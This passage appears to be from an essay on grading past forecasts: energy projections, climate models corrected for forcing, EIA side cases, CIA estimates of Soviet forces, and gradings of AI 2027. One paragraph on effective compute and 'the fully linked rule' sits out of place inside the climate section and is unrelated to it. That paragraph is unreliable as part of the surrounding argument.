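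In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast US energy use in 2000, assuming that oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 prices. Both prices were about right, but the forecast of 168 exajoules (EJ) was more than 60% higher than the 103 EJ the country used. Craig and colleagues report that models of this type give the right consumption only if the analyst enters energy prices several times higher than those that occurred. Better price forecasts would not have helped, because the models couldn't represent how technology would change.

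*Resources in America's Future*, a study published in 1963, predicted energy use in 1980 almost exactly, but only because two errors cancelled. Its growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the years after the 1973 oil embargo. The study would have looked reliable to anyone who checked only the 1980 figure, yet its medium projection for 2000, 141 EJ, was 37% too high. Checking the years before 1980 as well would have exposed the errors.

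### Climate projections with corrected inputs

The best-known evaluation of this kind, *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. The evaluators were climate scientists assessing their own field, and one of them, Gavin Schmidt, directs the NASA institute where James Hansen built one of the models evaluated.

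A climate projection needs a figure for **forcing**, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Forcing depends largely on what people emit, and McKitrick (2020) explains that emission forecasts come from socioeconomic projections outside the climate model. Forcing is therefore the driver, and the model's response to it is the rule. Some early modellers assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists. The actual level was about 414, so they would have projected too much warming even with perfect physics.

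Hausfather and colleagues checked the old models' projections without rerunning the models. Warming is roughly proportional to forcing, so they divided each projection's warming by its forcing and did the same for the observations. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming a decade from a forcing increase of 0.6 watts per square metre, and the world warmed by 0.2°C from an increase of 0.4. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both ratios are 0.5, so the model's response to forcing was right and the whole error came from the forcing used as input.

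"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared warming over time and found that 10 of 17 projections were consistent with observations. The number rose to 14 after allowing for errors in the forcing they assumed. The error in Hansen's scenario B came largely from its inputs, because it assumed faster growth than occurred in methane and in gases such as the CFCs, which governments went on to restrict.

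The same shortcut works for the fully linked rule, because that rule makes the logarithm of effective compute proportional to the logarithm of training compute. In the main projection, the first logarithm was 1.79 times the second. In the outcome it was exactly twice the second, since 6,561 is the square of 81, so efficiency improved more than the rule implied.

Correcting the inputs is complicated because scientists still don't know the actual forcing exactly and, as RealClimate notes, some kinds of forcing affect temperature more than others. "Consistent" is also an easy standard for the later projections to meet. One published in 2007 had only about ten years of observations to match, and a noisy record that short is consistent with a wide range of trends.

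A scientist deciding whether to trust the physics should use the count of 14 out of 17. Someone who had to plan for the actual temperature should use the count of 10, because their plan would have depended on the emissions assumptions as well as the physics.

### Energy side cases marked by their own agency

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a Reference case and several side cases in each edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook*, and it also reviews their accuracy. Earlier reviews concentrated on percentage errors in the Reference case. The latest, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), compares actual results with several kinds of case, and its findings are mostly about direction. It comes with a data file covering most cases since 2005.

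| Quantity | Compared with past projections |
|---|---|
| Total energy use | Lower |
| Natural gas production | Higher in nearly all cases, and in some years above the High Oil and Gas Supply case |
| Coal use and production | Fell faster than in the Reference case and most others |
| Wind and solar generation | Grew faster than in the Reference case from the 2010s |
| Average electricity price | Close to the Reference case or slightly below |

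The range of the gas forecast was clearly too narrow. The agency's branch for abundant supply assumed more gas and faster technical progress than the Reference case, but production still exceeded it in some years. The modellers had chosen the right driver but set its high value too low, because longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates improved productivity more than they had allowed for.

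The errors on wind and solar come partly from the Reference case's assumption that laws stay as they are and tax credits end on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits, so the outcome doesn't show that the projection was wrong about what would happen under unchanged law. But a power company that treated the Reference case as the most likely future would have planned for too little wind and solar. By the third or fourth extension, the agency had good reason to offer a branch in which the credits continued.

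The EIA also notes that errors on coal were larger in many High Economic Growth cases. These errors don't count against those cases, because the cases were conditional on faster growth, and the economy grew more slowly after the 2008 financial crisis than the agency had assumed.

The agency forecast electricity prices accurately, but its own explanation suggests that errors cancelled out. Fuel and renewable power cost less than expected, which offset the increases it had anticipated in capital and compliance costs. To find out how much of the accuracy was luck, the agency would have to rerun its model with the actual fuel prices, laws and growth rates. The retrospective explains the errors in words but doesn't include such a rerun. With the new data file, outsiders can do a simpler check by scoring the published case whose conditions came closest to what happened.

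In the 2026 edition of the outlook, a "Counterfactual Baseline" replaces the Reference case. RealEstateRama's *EIA releases the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) quotes the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, describing the outlook as "not a set of predictions". The new name makes the condition harder to miss, but anyone can still ask whether the model's response rule gives the right answer when the conditions hold.

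### Soviet forces and American forecasts of them

Some forecasts affect the thing they describe. In April 1989 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) completed *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces: An Evaluation of the Record*, a since-declassified review of American intelligence estimates that the agency had helped to write. According to later accounts, the CIA found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental attack forces.

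The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had found the opposite for the 1960s, when US officials repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The later estimators may have overcorrected. Averaging the errors of both periods would make the record look much better than it was, so a scorer should report the direction of error separately for each period.

The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a later volume about the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, makes the more basic criticism that estimators, with rare exceptions, failed to recognise that Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American ones. An alarming estimate could lead the United States to build more missiles, and the Soviet Union might then build more in response, making the estimate look better than it was. It could also lead to an arms agreement that made the same estimate look badly wrong.

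Craig and colleagues raise the same point about energy, where a forecast of shortages can prompt people to avoid them. Reviewers should therefore be careful when scoring such forecasts, but forecasters can also use this argument to excuse any failed warning. Branches help if the forecaster states in advance what would happen with and without a response. If the estimators had published one branch for an American build-up and another for restraint, a reviewer could have scored the branch for whichever policy the government adopted, though the other branch would have remained untested.

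### Predictions graded one at a time

Most published gradings don't test branches. Kahn and Wiener called the hundred technical innovations on their list "very likely" by 2000. A panel organised by Richard Albright later judged about 45% of them accurate, with about 80% accurate in computing and communications and fewer than half in the other fields. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident about the list, but the result doesn't show whether the Standard World or its eight variations were any good. A planner could have done well with either the list or the variations and badly with the other.

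The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell whether the predictions were bold enough to make this 48% hit rate impressive or so safe that it is poor.

The grader's opinions also affect the grade. Around 1980, Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy experts to mark 14 recent energy studies from A to E. They divided the experts into traditionalists, who favoured growth and nuclear power, and reformists, who favoured conservation and renewables. Traditionalists gave Amory Lovins's "soft energy paths", a low-energy scenario for the United States, an E for analytical quality, while reformists gave it an A−. Lovins was almost exactly right about total energy use in 2000, but his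 scenario had energy use falling by then, and it had actually risen by 1.7% a year during the 1990s, so neither group's mark looks entirely fair.

### How the makers of *AI 2027* graded it

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65.

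That figure depends on how the group combined the results. Seven of its 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group instead combined the results within each category and then across categories, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. It did this because most of its uncertainty about AI timelines concerns how much capability a given amount of compute will bring.

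The group cares more about the response rule than about the driver, and the results suggest that the rule was too optimistic. The scenario projected that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%, even though compute had grown roughly as projected. However, the group's best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If the largest run had stopped growing, one of the drivers was also below projection, and the rule explains less of the shortfall.

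The result of a check depends on the baseline. METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a corrected central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The forecast should be graded against the published curve, because that is what readers saw. The corrected run is more useful for judging whether the model was sound.

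The AI Futures Project's forecast of how much AI speeds up software research scored very badly, partly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start. It later concluded that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for early 2025. A member of the group, replying to an outside review on the blog Second Thoughts, wrote that the low score mostly reflected this change in the estimated level, not a change in the rate of progress. The group has called the grade arguably too harsh. But the error was real for readers who relied on the level, and grading the starting estimate and the growth rate separately would be clearest.

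When Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026, they estimated progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025, and split the estimate of AI's effect on research into public and internal versions. The higher figure therefore doesn't by itself show that events had caught up with the scenario. They considered the early-2026 part of the scenario accurate but the mid-2026 part less so, because China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects as the scenario described.

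Outside graders reach less favourable conclusions with other data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam examined real tasks inside OpenAI and found that the length of task AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend implied. The group's favourable 1.04 came from METR's benchmark tasks and covered an earlier period, so both results could be correct. Naam's result is more relevant for predicting the effect on companies, but METR's measure is closer to what the scenario projected.

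These gradings cover only the part of *AI 2027* before its two endings split in late 2027, so they don't test the branches. A good score on that shared path would give some reason to trust the response rule in the endings, but no evidence of how governments and developers will behave at the split.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) is an outside grading of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is worth copying. The scorecard mentions a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle that checked the essay's growth figures driver by driver. That audit is closer to what Hausfather and colleagues did, and forecasters need this kind of check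 to know which part of a model to repair.

### Whether branching helps

These evaluations show how forecasts turned out, but none compares branched forecasts with unbranched ones. The usual evidence that branches improve decisions comes from Shell. Craig and colleagues write that its scenario work made managers sensitive to surprises and let the company respond more readily after the 1973 oil embargo. That is plausible, but it is only one company in one crisis, with no comparison to a similar company that had a single forecast. Shell's planners also thought a disruption was the most likely outcome, so a single forecast from the same people might have helped almost as much.

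Experiments with scenarios have given mixed results. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning reduced framing bias among students, so that the wording of a problem influenced their choices less. In 2019 Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can make people's demand forecasts and production decisions worse. Tetlock's specialists gave inflated probabilities after working through detailed futures. These tasks differ greatly from a four-year forecast with a stated response rule, so they don't settle whether such a forecast helps, but they give reason to doubt that adding branches is harmless.

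More accurate forecasts might not lead to better decisions. The California Energy Commission found that its forecasts of peak electricity demand going back to 1988 were generally within 5% and tended to be too high, but California still had widespread power cuts in 2000 and 2001. A dry winter had reduced hydroelectric imports, neighbouring states were using more power, many plants shut down at once, and the market rules made manipulation possible. According to Craig and colleagues, virtually nobody had expected this combination. A forecast that changed one of these conditions at a time would probably have missed it, but a branch that combined several might have prompted someone to prepare.

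A direct test would give some planners a main projection alone and others the same projection with branches, then ask both groups to make the same decisions. Using old data with names and dates disguised would save waiting years for results. If 50% of decisions turned out well with a single projection and 60% with branches, researchers would need nearly 400 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A power company that decides on a few substations each decade can't tell from its own record whether branches improve its decisions.
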